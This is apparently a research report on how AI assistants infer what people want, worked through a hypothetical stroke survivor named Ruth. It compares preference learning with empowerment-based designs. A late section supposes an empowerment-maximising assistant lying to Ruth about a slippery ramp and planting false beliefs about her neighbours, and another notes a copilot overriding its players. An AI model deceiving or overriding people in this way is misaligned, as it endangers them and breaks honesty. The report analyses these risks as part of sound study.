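The biggest difference between the dogs and Ruth is what they stand to gain. A dog keeps wanting an electric shock to end, however often it fails to end it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that an animal can give up on something it still wants, but they provide little evidence about whether an animal would keep wanting something pleasant after the same treatment. Some findings in rats suggest that it might not. Baratta and colleagues report that after inescapable shock, rats show less preference for sugar water and run less in their wheels, although rats that could stop the shocks showed the same losses.

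Tafet and Ortiz Alonso list reduced interest in pleasurable things as a possible effect of learned helplessness, but at least these two losses can't be due to a lack of control. Similarly, the stroke itself might have dulled Ruth's pleasure in the garden, while the nine failures stopped her from trying the steps. If so, a safe trip down with the therapist might convince her that she can get there, but she might still not feel like going.

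## What preference-learning assistants conclude from long non-use

Ruth's assistant has data on only the 100 identical days, with none of this history. Its conclusions depend on how its designers set it up to infer what people want from their behaviour.

### Why engineers infer wants from behaviour

A machine that helps someone needs a measure of what counts as helping, and engineers often can't write one down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks with no obvious scoring rule. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes a person's actions and infers a reward function that would explain them. The reward function is a numerical score for how much she values different outcomes. Economists do much the same under the name "dynamic discrete choice".

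The method can work well. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Rawat and Rust report that the suggested routes improved by 16 to 24 per cent. Few travellers could have put those trade-offs into numbers. People can also be wrong about their own preferences, as *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* found with emails.

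A simpler system could learn to predict what Ruth does without estimating what she wants. It would be right about day 101 but have no basis for predicting what she would do with a ramp, because it has no data on her with one. An estimate of her preferences could carry over to the new situation. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily that past data offered little guide to what a tax cut would do. Economists estimated what car buyers valued and used the estimates to simulate lower taxes. The same method could predict what Ruth would do with a ramp if the estimate of her preferences were right.

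### How an untaken option comes to count as rejected

People don't always choose what they like best, so the algorithms usually assume only that they choose better options more often. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common version, Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person chooses option c from a choice set C is

P(c | C) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

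Here r(c) is how much she values the option, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set C, which contains the options the observer assumes she could have taken. β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best. Economists derive a closely related formula by assuming that she does choose the best option but knows things the observer doesn't, such as whether her leg aches this morning, so her choices look partly random.

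Suppose the assistant thinks Ruth chooses each day between the radio and the garden, and sets β at 1. It considers two possibilities, that the garden is worth 2 more to her than the radio and that it is worth 2 less. The formula gives a 12 per cent chance that she spends a given day with the radio if she prefers the garden, and an 88 per cent chance if she prefers the radio. Each day with the radio therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers it by 7.4. An assistant that began 90 per cent sure that she preferred the garden would be 55 per cent sure after one day, 14 per cent after two and 2 per cent after three.

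If the choice set excludes the garden, the radio is the only option left. Its probability is then 1 however much Ruth values the garden, so 100 days indoors leave the assistant's estimate at 90 per cent. The formula doesn't determine which options belong in the set. A designer who includes the garden is assuming that Ruth could have gone out every morning and chose not to.

Treating her as a less reliable chooser only slows the mistake, because random variation averages out over time but the steps are there every day. With β at 0.1, a Ruth who loved the garden would still choose the radio on 45 per cent of days, so one day indoors would be weak evidence. But 100 such days would multiply the odds against her preferring the garden by almost 500 million.

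Someone using the formula also couldn't tell from Ruth's indoor habits whether she was able to go out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the formula has a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that how often she chooses the radio compared with the telephone is the same whether or not the garden is an option.

### Mistakes about what she could have done

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) is an early analysis of what happens when a robot is wrong about a person's options. In its opening example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

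They sorted such mistakes by whether the robot assumes too many options, too few, or a mixture of both, and by whether the best option overall is really open to the person. The results below measure "regret", or how much worse the robot does by the person's true values than it would have done with the correct choice set. The examples with Ruth are this report's own.

| Class | Options the robot assumes | Ruth's version | Mean regret |
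|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too few; the best one is open to her | The assistant doesn't know that she could take a taxi to the park, but she likes the radio best anyway | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too many; the best one is open to her | It wrongly thinks she can manage the steps, but she likes the radio best anyway | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some missing and some extra; the best one is open to her | It makes both mistakes, but she likes the radio best anyway | −0.001 |
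| B2 | Too many; the best one is closed to her | It wrongly thinks she can manage the steps, and she would like the garden best | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some missing and some extra; the best one is closed to her | It makes both mistakes, and she would like the garden best | 2.059 |

The figures come from four simulated worlds, each a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and lava on some squares. A simulated person showed the robot the best route available to her, given how much she disliked lava and how much she disliked each step. The robot used the choice formula to infer those two values, then planned its own route. Freedman and colleagues ran 24 cases for each class, with randomly generated choice sets. Median regret was zero for every class, so most mistakes did no harm. The high average in B3 reflects a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7.

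When the person's favourite option was available to her, the robot's overestimating and underestimating her options had equal and opposite effects. Freedman and colleagues proved that this follows from symmetry. If she would make the same choice from her real set of options and from the set the robot assumes she has, swapping the two sets turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one.

In B3, the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. One simulated person had only two routes, both terrible, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot compared it with shorter, safer routes that she couldn't take, and inferred that she preferred lava and longer routes. It is usually less dangerous if the robot's only mistake is to include options she doesn't have, because its set still contains the worse routes she turned down.

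That protection requires her to have had at least two options. If Ruth can't manage the steps, she has only one when the question is whether to stay in or go out. If she longs for the garden, the assistant sees her "choose" the worse of the two options it assumes she has, and it updates in the wrong direction, although its only mistake was to assume one option too many. The average of 0.228 is also misleadingly reassuring because Freedman and colleagues' robot observed only one route, and assuming too many options tended to leave it less confident than it should have been. Ruth's assistant repeats its mistaken inference 100 times and becomes almost certain of the wrong conclusion.

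A fifth grid came closer to a real human error. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since people often take "goal" to mean "end". She therefore overlooked a route that avoided the lava and showed the robot a long one through some of it. The robot assumed she had considered the safe route and rejected it. This one extra option produced a regret of 0.666, nearly three times the average for B2, though this is a single case.

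Freedman and colleagues tentatively advise designers to err towards assuming too many options, because this makes the worst class of error less likely. For Ruth, that advice would put the garden into the choice set, which is the error to avoid. It is also the harder error to detect, because nothing she did would contradict it, whereas her first trip down the steps would reveal that an assistant had wrongly left the garden out. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random choice sets are unrealistic, and suggest that a robot might check its assumptions with the person. "Can you get down those steps?" is at least a different question from "Would you like to go out?", though Ruth would answer it wrongly if she underestimated herself.

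### Ruth's 100 days in numbers

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the assistant's conclusion depends on whether it assumes Ruth is able to get to the garden. Suppose that before the 100 days begin, the assistant is 90 per cent sure that she wants to go there. If she wants to go and can, she has a 10 per cent chance of going on any given day, because rain, tiredness or a phone call from her sister may keep her in. If she doesn't want to go, she never does.

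The chance that a willing and able woman stays in for 100 days running is 0.9 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.000027. If the assistant takes it for granted that Ruth can manage the steps, then by Bayes' rule the probability that she wants the garden is

(0.9 × 0.000027) / (0.9 × 0.000027 + 0.1) ≈ 0.0002

or 0.02 per cent. The assistant would put the ramp away with a clear conscience.

Suppose it had instead allowed a 20 per cent chance that she can't manage the steps, whether or not she wants to. Of 100 women in Ruth's position, 90 would want the garden and 10 wouldn't. Of the 90, 18 couldn't get to it. After 100 days, almost all of the other 72 would have been out at least once. That leaves about 28 women who have never gone, 18 of whom want to, so the probability that Ruth wants the garden is about 64 per cent.

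| Days without a trip | Probability that she wants the garden, if the assistant assumes she is able | The same, if it allows a 20% chance that she is unable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 76% | 81% |
| 30 | 28% | 68% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 64% |
| 365 | Practically 0 | 64% |

The second assistant learns mostly about Ruth's ability. Of the 28 women who never go, 20 can't manage the steps, so its estimate of the chance that Ruth can't rises from 20 per cent to 71 per cent. Once it has ruled out that she is both willing and able, further non-use barely changes its estimates of her willingness or ability.

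The 64 per cent estimate depends heavily on the starting 20 per cent chance of inability. If the assistant had started with a 5 per cent chance, its estimate would settle at 31 per cent, and with a 50 per cent chance, at 82 per cent. Further non-use would never show which starting point was right, so a physiotherapist's report would help much more than another year of watching.

The calculation also assumes that inability is unrelated to wanting, which may be false. A keen gardener might be more able to garden because she had a rail fitted years ago, or less able because she has worn out her knees. If the overall chance of inability stays at 20 per cent but can be related to wanting in any way, the estimate could lie anywhere from 50 to 67 per cent. Economists face the same difficulty. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) notes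 that when people's options may depend on their preferences in any way, an analyst can generally find only a range of possible preferences.

As a practical shortcut, that work proposes treating the options a person has chosen in the past as the ones she considers. If the assistant's records began after the stroke, those options would not include the garden, and staying in would no longer count as evidence against it. But if Ruth's daughter loaded ten years of earlier photographs and diaries, the assistant would include the garden and again treat each day indoors as a rejection of it.

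So far, every woman who wanted the garden at the start still wants it. Suppose instead that half of the 18 who wanted it but couldn't get there have stopped wanting it. Now only nine of the 28 want it, so the probability that Ruth wants it now is 32 per cent. If all nine whose interest faded would want it again once it was open and they knew it, the probability of a counterfactual want is still 64 per cent. The record of trips is the same whether or not their interest faded. An assistant that used a single number for "what Ruth wants" would have to choose between her present want and her counterfactual one, and its designers may not have noticed that choice.

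### Learning ability from attempts

Some researchers have built robots that estimate what a person can do and what she wants at the same time. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, had people and a robot fill a shopping list that only the person could see. The people couldn't pick up a bottle of corrosive cleaner, and the robot wasn't told this. In their simulations, the robot initially estimated that the human was fully capable, the same assumption that produced the 0.02 per cent, but it revised this estimate by counting successes and failures.

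Twenty-eight people took part, though the researchers dropped four for failing a consistency check. Over the last three of five rounds, participants whose robot learned about abilities scored higher than those whose robot inferred only the shopping list. Participants could also signal that they wanted an item but couldn't pick it up. If Ruth made such a gesture towards the back door, it would be better evidence of whether she wants to go out than her 100 days indoors.

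*Smart Help* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to a simulated home. A simulated person with limits on what she could reach, lift, open or switch on tried to make coffee or tidy a room. The helper observed what she attempted and whether it worked, and learned to assist with the part she couldn't manage instead of taking over. This is close to what Ruth needs, but the simulated person is a program that always tries to complete its tasks and never becomes discouraged. The helper also judges her from a short window of recent steps, because goals in the kitchen change quickly. If Ruth's failed attempts all came in her first fortnight at home, they would have dropped out of such a window long before day 100.

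If women who don't want the garden never try the steps, then seeing Ruth try once and fail would show both that she wanted it then and that she couldn't get there. After she stops trying, the assistant has no such attempts to observe.

Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, estimate a person's goals and skill together. In simulation, this gave far smaller errors than starting from wrong assumptions about the person. But they define expertise as the ability to choose the actions that best serve one's own aims, and measure it by how much a person's choices vary. Ruth's choices never vary, so by that measure she could be mistaken for an expert whose goal is to stay indoors.

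### What more data of the same kind cannot settle

These problems would remain with perfect records. If f is a rule that gives the behaviour resulting from each possible reward function, an algorithm can't distinguish two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, whenever

f(R₁) = f(R₂)

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) uses this condition to work out which reward functions an algorithm cannot tell apart. If Ruth can't manage the steps, she behaves the same way whether she loves the garden or loathes it.

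Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that the rule will always be partly wrong, because a complete account of how people's behaviour relates to their preferences would have to solve many of the main problems of psychology. They also report Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's (2018) proof that learning the rule from the same data always allows absurd solutions, even for an algorithm that favours simple explanations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention one, a person who acts so as to satisfy her preferences as little as possible. Ruth would stay in if she disliked gardens and acted sensibly, but also if she loved them and acted like this person. Anyone would reject the second explanation, but they would be relying on what they already know about people.

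Economists have found a similar limit when people overlook some of their options. According to *Exogenous Consideration and Extended Random Utility* (2024), any choices that a standard model explains by people overlooking options can also be explained by a model in which they consider everything. The two models agree about the range of choices that might follow a price change. But if people do overlook options, an analyst can't put a meaningful limit on how much they would gain if someone drew their attention to one. Telling Ruth about a ramp she hasn't noticed is an example. Being unable to use an option is different from overlooking it, but either can remove it from the choice set.

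More varied data would narrow the possibilities, but not always to one. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (2026) considers how often people would watch a given title if a streaming service added others it has never offered. Many predictions fit the existing data, so an analyst can give only a range. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) notes that for some models of imperfect rationality, several explanations remain even when the analyst has seen a person choose from every possible menu. Some economists have therefore suggested using evidence other than choices. Ruth's hand on the back door would be such evidence.

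A person's preferences are harder to infer while she is still finding out what works for her. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from someone who starts out choosing badly and improves. They first assume that she is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that the average amount she loses by not taking the best action shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which action is best for her by guessing that it is the last one she took, but he can't count on learning how much she values the others.

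In the proof, someone takes the same action every time. She may value only that action or value all her options equally, and her behaviour would be the same either way. Whatever the observer predicts, he will be wrong in at least one of these two cases, and his total error grows in proportion to how long he watches. If Ruth could reach the garden, 100 days with the radio would not show whether she disliked the garden or was indifferent between it and the radio.

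Even the guarantee about the best action fails in the earlier example where Ruth gave up after nine failed attempts. Each attempt from day 60 onwards would have been worth 8 to her, and she misses this gain every morning. Her average loss doesn't shrink, so she isn't a no-regret learner. An observer who assumed she was would conclude that staying in suited her best.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a stronger result by assuming that the learner's estimates approach the truth and that she chooses by the noisy formula. The observer can then recover how much she values each option from how often she takes it. However, this calculation uses the logarithm of that frequency, and the guarantee holds only after she has tried every option at least once. Ruth has not taken the garden on any of the 100 days, so the observer cannot calculate its value because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

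### Laying the ramp and watching

Skalse and Abate mention earlier work showing that an observer can reduce the ambiguity by combining observations of a person in several environments. If there were a ramp over the steps, the assistant would see Ruth in a second environment.

Of the 28 women who haven't been out, 18 want to use the garden. This example assumes that none of the 18 has lost interest, that all 28 women now have ramps they know work, and that each woman who wants to go out has a 10 per cent chance of doing so each day. After 30 days, fewer than one of the 18, on average, will not have gone out, along with all ten of the others. If Ruth still hasn't used her ramp by then, the probability that she wants to use the garden has fallen from 64 per cent to 7 per cent.

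But Ruth may not believe that the ramp works, perhaps because her failures on the steps have taught her to expect another. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* has a similar example of someone walking through a town where the noodle shop is closed. The walker's route may be evidence of how much they like noodles if they think the shop is open, but if they know it is closed, they are equally likely to take that route however much they like noodles. Similarly, if Ruth thinks the ramp won't hold her, she will stay inside whether or not she loves the garden.

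Suppose there is only a 20 per cent chance that Ruth trusts the ramp, again regardless of whether she wants the garden. Of the 18 women who want to go out, three or four trust their ramps, and nearly all of those will have used them within 30 days. The other 14 or so stay in, as do the ten who don't want to go out. The probability that Ruth wants the garden is then 59 per cent, and another year of non-use would not change it.

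The difference between 7 and 59 per cent comes entirely from an assumption about what she believes, so the assistant would do better to check that assumption. It could ask whether she thinks the ramp is safe, or a neighbour of about her weight could walk down it while she watched. If that convinced her that the ramp was safe and she still didn't use it for another 30 days, the 59 per cent would fall to about 6.

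## What assistants built to widen human options conclude from non-use

An assistant that tries to work out whether Ruth wants the garden has to guess what she can do and what she believes, and watching her stay indoors for 100 days can't show whether it guessed well. It could instead lay the ramp simply because the ramp would let her do something she can't do now. Then it doesn't need to know whether she will go out, and it won't be misled if the steps have made her want the garden less. Several researchers have designed assistants on this principle. These assistants try to increase how much a person's actions can affect what happens next, which is usually measured with a quantity from information theory called empowerment.

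### The case for not guessing

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches in a simulated world. A person walks towards a goal on a grid, but her way is blocked by objects that only the assistant can move. In one arrangement, four blocks surround her. With an assistant that inferred her goal from her movements, she reached it in all 100 trials when the assistant considered only two possible goals and one was hers. She succeeded in half the trials when it treated every space on the grid as a possible goal, and in 55 per cent when it considered two goals and neither was hers.

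The failures happened because the assistant put a block on the place she wanted to reach. She then stood next to the block and waited, and since she no longer moved, the assistant learned nothing more about where she wanted to go. A second assistant moved blocks to increase the number of different positions in which the person and the blocks could end up, without considering goals. With its help she reached her goal in every trial, but she needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the first assistant had a short list of possible goals that included hers.

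Ruth in her kitchen is much like the person waiting beside the block. Du and colleagues note that if the assistant had switched to increasing the person's empowerment at that point, it would have moved the block out of the way.

A test in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) resembles the ramp even more closely. A simulated person wanted to reach a square behind a locked door that she couldn't open. The robot didn't know her goal and treated every open square as somewhere she might want to be. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way. It didn't treat the fact that she had never been through the door as a reason to leave it locked.

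Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, want a robot to form no beliefs about a person's actual goals, because goals change, behaviour doesn't reliably identify them, and any prediction of them is uncertain. Their measure of human power is inspired by Sen's idea of capability, and they hypothesise that an assistant can be both safe and useful without knowing what anyone wants.

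This approach is attractive in Ruth's case because the ramp would stay available even though she is content without it. Elster feared a utilitarian would treat such contentment as a reason to put the ramp away. Ruth could also stay in without the assistant having to treat her "no" as a symptom.

Whether the design is immune to adapted wants depends on how much of Ruth's actual behaviour goes into the measurement, and researchers differ on that. None of them considers someone in Ruth's position, and the figures for her come from applying their formulas to an invented case.

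### What her actions could bring about

The original version of empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005, is a channel capacity. Engineers use channel capacity for the most information a telephone line can carry. Here the "line" runs from a person's actions to the state of the world afterwards:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

I(A; S′ | s) is the mutual information between her action A and the later state S′, given that she starts in state s. It measures how much better someone could predict where she ends up if they knew what she did. The maximum is taken over every possible way of choosing her actions, including ways she would never choose. Du and colleagues point out that these ways of choosing are used only in the calculation and never to generate behaviour.

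Suppose the only outcomes that matter are Ruth spending the morning indoors or in the garden. If she can't manage the steps, she ends up indoors whatever she does, so her empowerment is 0 bits. With the ramp, she can choose either place, so her empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. On this measure, the ramp adds 1 bit even though she has lost interest in the garden, and it would still add 1 bit after 1,000 days of non-use.

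But someone has to decide what each of her actions would lead to. In the grid experiment, the assistant assumed that the person could move into any free space next to her. An assistant that made the same assumption in Ruth's house would see three unobstructed steps and credit her with 1 bit already, so the ramp would add nothing. Du and colleagues give the example of a robot that operates several doors. Opening one doesn't help because it is too small for the person, and opening another doesn't help because it leads somewhere she can already go. An assistant that overestimates what Ruth can do would treat the ramp like that second door.

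It could allow for doubt about her ability. If it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she can't manage the steps, the ramp is worth 0.2 bits on average. After 100 days, the assistant that allowed for inability had raised this chance from 20 to 71 per cent, which would make the ramp worth 0.71 bits, so non-use would count in favour of the ramp.

That rise depended on the assumption that 90 per cent of women like Ruth want the garden. If only 10 per cent did, we would expect most women who can manage the steps to spend 100 days indoors too, and the chance that Ruth can't manage them would rise only from 20 to 22 per cent. So an assistant that learns her abilities from what she doesn't do still has to guess what she wants.

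An assistant that maximises channel capacity would lay a ramp even for the woman who never cared for gardens, and she would have to step round it every day. Du and colleagues' robot maximises a general reward for things like avoiding collisions, plus the person's empowerment multiplied by a chosen weight, so a designer could subtract a penalty for clutter. But how much clutter is reasonable depends a good deal on whether she would ever use the ramp, which the designer would again have to guess.

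Bits also don't measure how much each outcome matters. Suppose the assistant counts each of the 30 stations on Ruth's radio as a different way to spend the morning. The ramp adds the garden as a 31st outcome, a gain of about 0.05 bits, while a new radio with 30 extra stations would add a full bit. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the results can be distorted when some goals come in many more variations than others. Someone has to decide that the garden counts for more than another station, much as Nussbaum had to decide what belonged on her list.

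Channel capacity is also slow to calculate in complicated settings. Du and colleagues therefore use a shortcut, in which the assistant simulates random action sequences and takes the variance of the states they end in. Twenty people tested this in a computer game about landing a spacecraft, with a software copilot that could change their commands. They landed successfully 33 per cent of the time when the copilot's training included the shortcut and 17 per cent when it didn't.

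For Ruth, the assistant would simulate a woman who picks her actions at random, so her real habits again play no part. If the assistant scores being indoors as 0 and being in the garden as 1, the variance is 0.25 with the ramp and 0 without it. But the variance can be just as high when Ruth has no control. If her son tossed a coin every morning and carried her outside on heads, whatever she said, it would also be 0.25. Du and colleagues accept that the shortcut works only if randomness is low and much the same everywhere.

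### What her actions do bring about

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) calculate the mutual information from how the person actually behaves, rather than from the best she could do, and call the result effective empowerment. They do this partly because an assistant can observe only what people do, and partly because they want it to help people reach the states they care about instead of all possible states. On this view, the assistant has no reason to remove obstacles to an option that nobody uses.

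Their full measure adds up the influence of a person's actions over time and gives less weight to the future. Ruth's case is simpler if each morning is a single choice with a certain outcome. If she goes out on a proportion p of mornings, her effective empowerment with the ramp is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This comes to 1 bit if she goes half the time, 0.47 bits if she goes one morning in ten, and 0.08 bits if one in a hundred. It is zero if she never goes, which makes the ramp worth nothing. Oddly, the ramp is also worth nothing if she goes every morning, because her behaviour then never varies and so can't account for any difference in where she ends up.

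A value of zero seems right for the woman who never cared for gardens, though it is wrong for a woman who would love to go out but is sure the ramp won't hold her. Effective empowerment can't distinguish the two because they behave the same way.

Myers and colleagues prove a result that might seem to protect her. Under certain assumptions, when the assistant looks far enough ahead,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × average reward

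Here β again measures how reliably the person picks the better option, and e is about 2.72. The average is over the goals she might have. If her effective empowerment is high, she must on average be getting a fair amount of what she wants. But the inequality gives only a lower bound. If her effective empowerment is zero, it implies only that her average reward is at least zero, which would be true whether she was happy with the radio or longing to be outside.

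The proof also assumes what Myers and colleagues call skill coverage, which means that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all the states of the world. They suggest reading these goals as one person's possible aims or as those of a population who want different things. Under this assumption, Ruth would want the garden about as often as anything else, so it doesn't fit someone whose wants have shrunk to the kitchen. They say the argument could work for other distributions of goals, with a correction for states that people want more often.

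The assistant has an advantage in learning by trial and error alongside the person. If it laid the ramp and Ruth began going out on half her mornings, it would find that the ramp was worth 1 bit. But it could go wrong by predicting how she would use the ramp from her behavior over 100 days without one, or by laying the ramp before she trusts it and finding that nothing changes.

One of their experiments shows how closely such an assistant follows a person's lead. In a cooking game, it waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. Helping with the partner's chosen pot gave the partner's actions more effect. In Ruth's house, the same approach would favour what she already does. The assistant might bring her the radio listings and tune in her serials, and have no reason to go near the back door. The partner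 in the game was a program that imitated human players, and Myers and colleagues note that they didn't test their method with real people.

They also warn that empowerment can conflict with what a person has chosen. A couple who have a child can go to fewer places on holiday, but people don't want an assistant that discourages them from having children. Du and colleagues saw a similar conflict in their spacecraft game when they gave empowerment too much weight. The copilot tended to override the player and hover, which kept the craft easy to control but meant it never landed. If Ruth wanted to give her garden to the neighbour with the bad-tempered cat, an assistant built to widen her options might hinder her.

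### How she would do if she wanted to

Heitzig and Potham avoid both extremes by asking how likely a person would be to attain each possible goal if she had it. For a person h and a goal g, they define her capability in state s as follows:

- C(s) = 1 if the goal already holds in s.
- C(s) = γ × (the expected value of C in the next state) if it doesn't.
- C(s) = 0 if there are no further states and the goal doesn't hold.

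The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes distant success count for less. Capability is therefore a discounted probability of success. The expected value depends on what the assistant will do, what other people will do, and how h herself would behave if g were her goal. Her individual power combines her capabilities for all her possible goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s)^ζ

The sum runs over the goals, and the exponent ζ is greater than 1 so that two reliable options count for more than several unreliable ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. Ruth would then have −1 bit of power if her son tossed a coin to decide where she spent the morning, compared with 1 bit if she had full control over two outcomes.

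Ignoring the discount, suppose her two possible goals are a morning indoors and a morning in the garden. She can always stay indoors. Without the ramp, she has no chance of reaching the garden, so her power is log₂(1² + 0²), or 0 bits. If she would surely get there with the ramp, her power rises to log₂(1² + 1²), or 1 bit. The ramp adds that bit even if she never wants to go out, as long as she would succeed if she did.

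The formula still needs a model of how she would behave if she wanted to go, even though it seems to solve the problem of adapted wants. Heitzig and Potham deliberately make this model realistic. They show that channel capacity in effect treats people as perfectly rational, so an assistant that maximised it would offer as many options as it could. Their assistant would stop adding options when a longer menu made people too likely to pick the wrong one. If β is 2, the best menu has about six options.

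One model that they suggest combines habit with imperfect choice. With some probability, a person does what she usually does, and otherwise she chooses by the noisy formula that preference-learning assistants use. Suppose the assistant fits this model to Ruth's 100 days and concludes that she acts from habit 90 per cent of the time, which means staying in. On the other mornings, it thinks she would be as likely to go as not, even if she wanted to. Her chance of reaching the garden is then 5 per cent, and her power with the ramp is

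log₂(1² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.004 bits

The exponent makes a low chance count for very little. With an exponent of 1, the ramp would still be worth only 0.07 bits.

The table compares the three measures, assuming that Ruth can't manage the steps and that the ramp itself is sound.

| Ruth once the ramp is down | Channel capacity | Effective empowerment | Power over possible goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes half the time, and always gets there when she wants to | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
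| Goes on one morning in a hundred, but would always get there if she wanted to | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 1 bit |
| Never goes because she doesn't care to, but would always get there if she did | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Never goes because she has given up, with a 5 per cent chance of getting there if she wanted to | 1 bit | 0 | 0.004 bits |

In the last column, the ramp is worth nearly 300 times as much for the woman with no interest in it as for the woman who has given up. Heitzig and Potham do not draw this conclusion, and it depends on fitting the model to Ruth. To fit it properly, the assistant would have to know on which mornings she wanted to go to the garden. If she wanted to go every day and stayed in, she is very unlikely to get there, but if she never wanted to go, her record is no evidence of how she would do if she did. So although the design was meant to work without guessing her goals,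 the assistant needs to know them to learn how she pursues them.

A designer could use a model of people in general instead. Most people who want to be in their garden and have a ramp will go, so the ramp would again be worth close to 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham favour general statistics over data about individuals for listing the goals people might have. In the locked-door test, the robot likewise worked out how someone with each possible goal would behave, without using anyone's past behaviour. But an assistant that used only a general model would miss Ruth's fear of falling, and might treat its job as done once the ramp was down. Heitzig and Potham similarly warn that a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour could lead to "wishful thinking".

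They also consider what happens when a person gives an order by mistake. In their example, a person presses the wrong button one time in ten, and the robot asks once and then obeys. Similarly, if Ruth told the assistant to put the ramp away, it might ask her to confirm. This is a sensible precaution against slips of the tongue, but Ruth would confirm the order because her "no" is sincere.

### Convincing her that the ramp works

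If the figure is low because of what Ruth expects, the assistant can raise it by changing her expectations. Suppose she watches her neighbour walk down the ramp and back up, and from then on she would reach the garden 95 per cent of the times she wanted to. Her power would rise from 0.004 to 0.93 bits. Almost all of this comes from the demonstration, although the gain would be impossible without the ramp.

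This fits the hopes of Heitzig and Potham, who expect their assistant to give people useful information, reduce uncertainty and teach skills, because people who know more can attain more of their goals. It also makes their measure a better fit than channel capacity for someone who has given up, since channel capacity is already at its maximum when the ramp is down, whether or not Ruth believes in it.

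Heitzig and Potham describe a simple case in which expecting to do badly leads a person to do badly. She can repeatedly choose between an action that earns a reward and lets her choose again, and one that earns nothing and ends her chances for good. For some levels of rationality, their equations have three solutions. In one example, she takes the good action about 52, 59 or 72 per cent of the time. In the lowest solution, she doesn't expect to do well later, so keeping her chances open seems hardly worth it, and she does badly. They present this as a difficulty for computing the measure, not as a theory of giving up. Still, it suggests that an assistant could find more than one consistent model of Ruth, including one in which she gets little from her mornings in the garden because she expects little from them.

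An assistant that gains by changing Ruth's expectations also has a reason to mislead her. Suppose the ramp is too slippery on wet mornings, and she would have to turn back four times in ten. She might not bother to try if the assistant told her so. But if it assured her that the ramp was fine in all weathers and she always tried, she would get there 60 per cent of the time, and her power would be log₂(1² + 0.6²), or 0.44 bits. The assistant would gain from the lie, at least until she stopped believing the assistant or fell and lost other abilities. Heitzig and Potham count future power, so a serious risk of injury would weigh against lying.

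They acknowledge a closely related problem. Their robot might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if accurate beliefs would make those people less able to reach their goals. For example, it might tell Ruth that the neighbours never look over the fence. They suggest penalising the robot when a person's beliefs about other people's behaviour differ from its own. That would discourage the story about the neighbours, but the penalty as they describe it doesn't cover Ruth's beliefs about the ramp.

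## Whether wants return when a restriction is lifted

How much a ramp would help Ruth depends partly on whether her interest in the garden would come back. Elster expected an adapted preference to reverse when the old options returned. Baber thought that people who take a better option when it appears had usually preferred it all along. Neither ran an experiment. Psychologists and doctors have studied people who lost an option, got one back or heard of a new one, but few asked them directly what they wanted. Many of these people were taking tests, recovering from surgery or relearning to use a weak arm. Someone who returns to an old activity may have started to want it again, may have wanted it all along and only now found out that she could do it, or may have recovered a skill.

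### Expecting less from success after a failure

Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent tested whether failing makes a goal look better, as grass looks greener on the other side of a fence, or worse, as the grapes did to the fox in the fable (*Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter*, Scientific American). According to Pedersen (2020), in *Greener grass or sour grapes*, they ran six experiments with 1,304 people. In five of them, people did a practice round of a cognitive test and then heard that they had done well or badly. In the other, the feedback was about their academic performance. The researchers assigned the feedback at random, so any difference between the groups was probably due to the feedback.

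People who heard that they had done badly expected to feel less happy about a later top score than the other participants expected to feel. But when the researchers gave everyone a top score, they were just as happy with it as the rest.

This is a change in belief, and Ruth could be making the same mistake if she says that she wouldn't enjoy the garden anyway. But the participants had very little time to lose interest, and enjoying a prize doesn't show that a person wanted it beforehand. Ruth might be delighted by a morning in the garden even if she hadn't missed it.

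### Whether choosing changes what people like

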